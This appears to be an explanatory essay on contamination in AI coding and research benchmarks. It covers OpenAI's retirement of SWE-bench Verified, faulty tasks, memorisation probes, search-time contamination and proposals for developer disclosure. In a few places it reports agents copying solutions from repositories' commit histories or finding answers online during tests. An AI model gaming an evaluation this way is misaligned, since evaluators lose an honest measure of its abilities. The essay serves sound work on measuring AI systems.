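OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks and keep 500. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tasks and contamination as the reasons.

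Reviewers examined 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the suite. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, an agent relying only on the descriptions could score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

The first sign of contamination was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it still got credit for something it couldn't have worked out from the task.

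OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per task. In published examples, all three reproduced details of the original repairs. Gemini gave details of both a task's description and its repair when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints, and people reviewed the published ones.

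These examples prove that some of the tasks were in the models' training data. OpenAI's claim that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects this exposure is plausible, but it doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. The exposure is still a good reason to stop using the benchmark to compare models, since one developer's training data may include more of the tasks than another's.

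OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because OpenAI's tests had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already removed the benchmark from its rankings. Artificial Analysis had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

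### Answers found during the test

An agent can copy a solution from a commit history or find a benchmark's answers online without having seen the task in training. Researchers call the online case search-time contamination. Testing a model without internet access prevents this but doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so evaluators need to check for the two problems separately. Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench tasks, and seven led directly to the solution.

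*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that search the web to answer medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set of exam questions, one agent found a page containing the answer for about 24% of the questions and answered more than 95% of those correctly. A language model was used to flag the leaked answers. When checked against human labels on another set, it had no false positives but missed about one leak in six.

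The reported effect of contamination, an increase in scores of up to 4%, is uncertain. The figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions for which no suspicious web address appeared in its search results, but those questions may have been harder. It found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could have raised its score by at most two points.

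Luo and Peng (2026) avoid this problem in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* by testing the same question under different conditions. In one, the agent can find a source with the correct answer, while in another the source looks the same but gives a wrong answer. Three small and medium-sized models scored 19 to 26 points higher with the correct source, so their success depended heavily on what they found. The gap includes both the points gained from a right answer and those lost to a wrong one, and a third condition with no added source helps to separate the two. Luo and Peng state that the method doesn't reveal what a model saw in training.

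When the correct answer was split across two sources, access to it still raised scores, but a detector that examined one source at a time no longer worked. A check of search logs can therefore miss an answer that the agent pieces together. Evaluators can still control what an agent finds during a test much more easily than what it saw in training, because they can block websites, remove commit histories and read a record of everything the agent opened.

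### What developers could disclose

Developers could supply the missing numbers without publishing their training data. For each public suite, they could report how many tasks have close equivalents in training (*c*) and give separate scores for those tasks (*a*) and the rest (*g*). They could also publish the cutoff date for each stage of training data, which would help auditors settle the question Yang and colleagues had to leave open.

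Overlap statistics would need to come with a description of the method. In Olmo's data, researchers found equivalents for 28% or 76% of CodeForces problems, depending on how many candidates they checked. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend publishing a score on a related control benchmark on which the model does well above chance. If training raises the main score but not the control score, the improvement may be shallow.

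For agents, a list of training environments would be more useful than a count of similar texts, but it would have to describe the environments' tools and rules as well as their subjects. A list that mentioned only local search would have made the medical tasks in Lv and colleagues' study look new, although their tools were linked in the same way as the local search tools. For a planning benchmark, developers could say whether any training environment included irreversible actions, choices whose downsides appear later, or tools that fail permanently.

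A developer could let an independent auditor check these reports by running a fixed search program on the private data and publishing only the totals. The auditor would still depend on the developer to supply all the data.

### What new and private tests can replace

OpenAI recommends that experts write tests privately, and that anyone who publishes a benchmark protect it with passwords or canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that developers can search for to keep a file out of training. It works only if developers search for it and nobody copies the tasks without it. Private tests also have drawbacks, because outsiders can't inspect them for faults, and testing a closed model usually requires sending the tasks to its developer's servers.

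Newly generated tasks can rule out the possibility that an agent memorised the answers, but it may still have practised the method in training. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, generated new problems from old domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified half of those domains even under random names. Tasks with new rules are a stronger test, although they may still have the same structure as something in training. Once people publish the tasks, or developers start training on similar ones, evaluators need to write new ones.

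Predicting how an agent will perform on a particular kind of work may not require knowing what its training covered. The travel company with a new airline could write 100 rebooking tasks under that airline's rules, keep them private and see how many the agent completes. That would estimate the agent's success rate on the company's own requests but wouldn't explain it, so the company would have to test the agent again before adding another airline.
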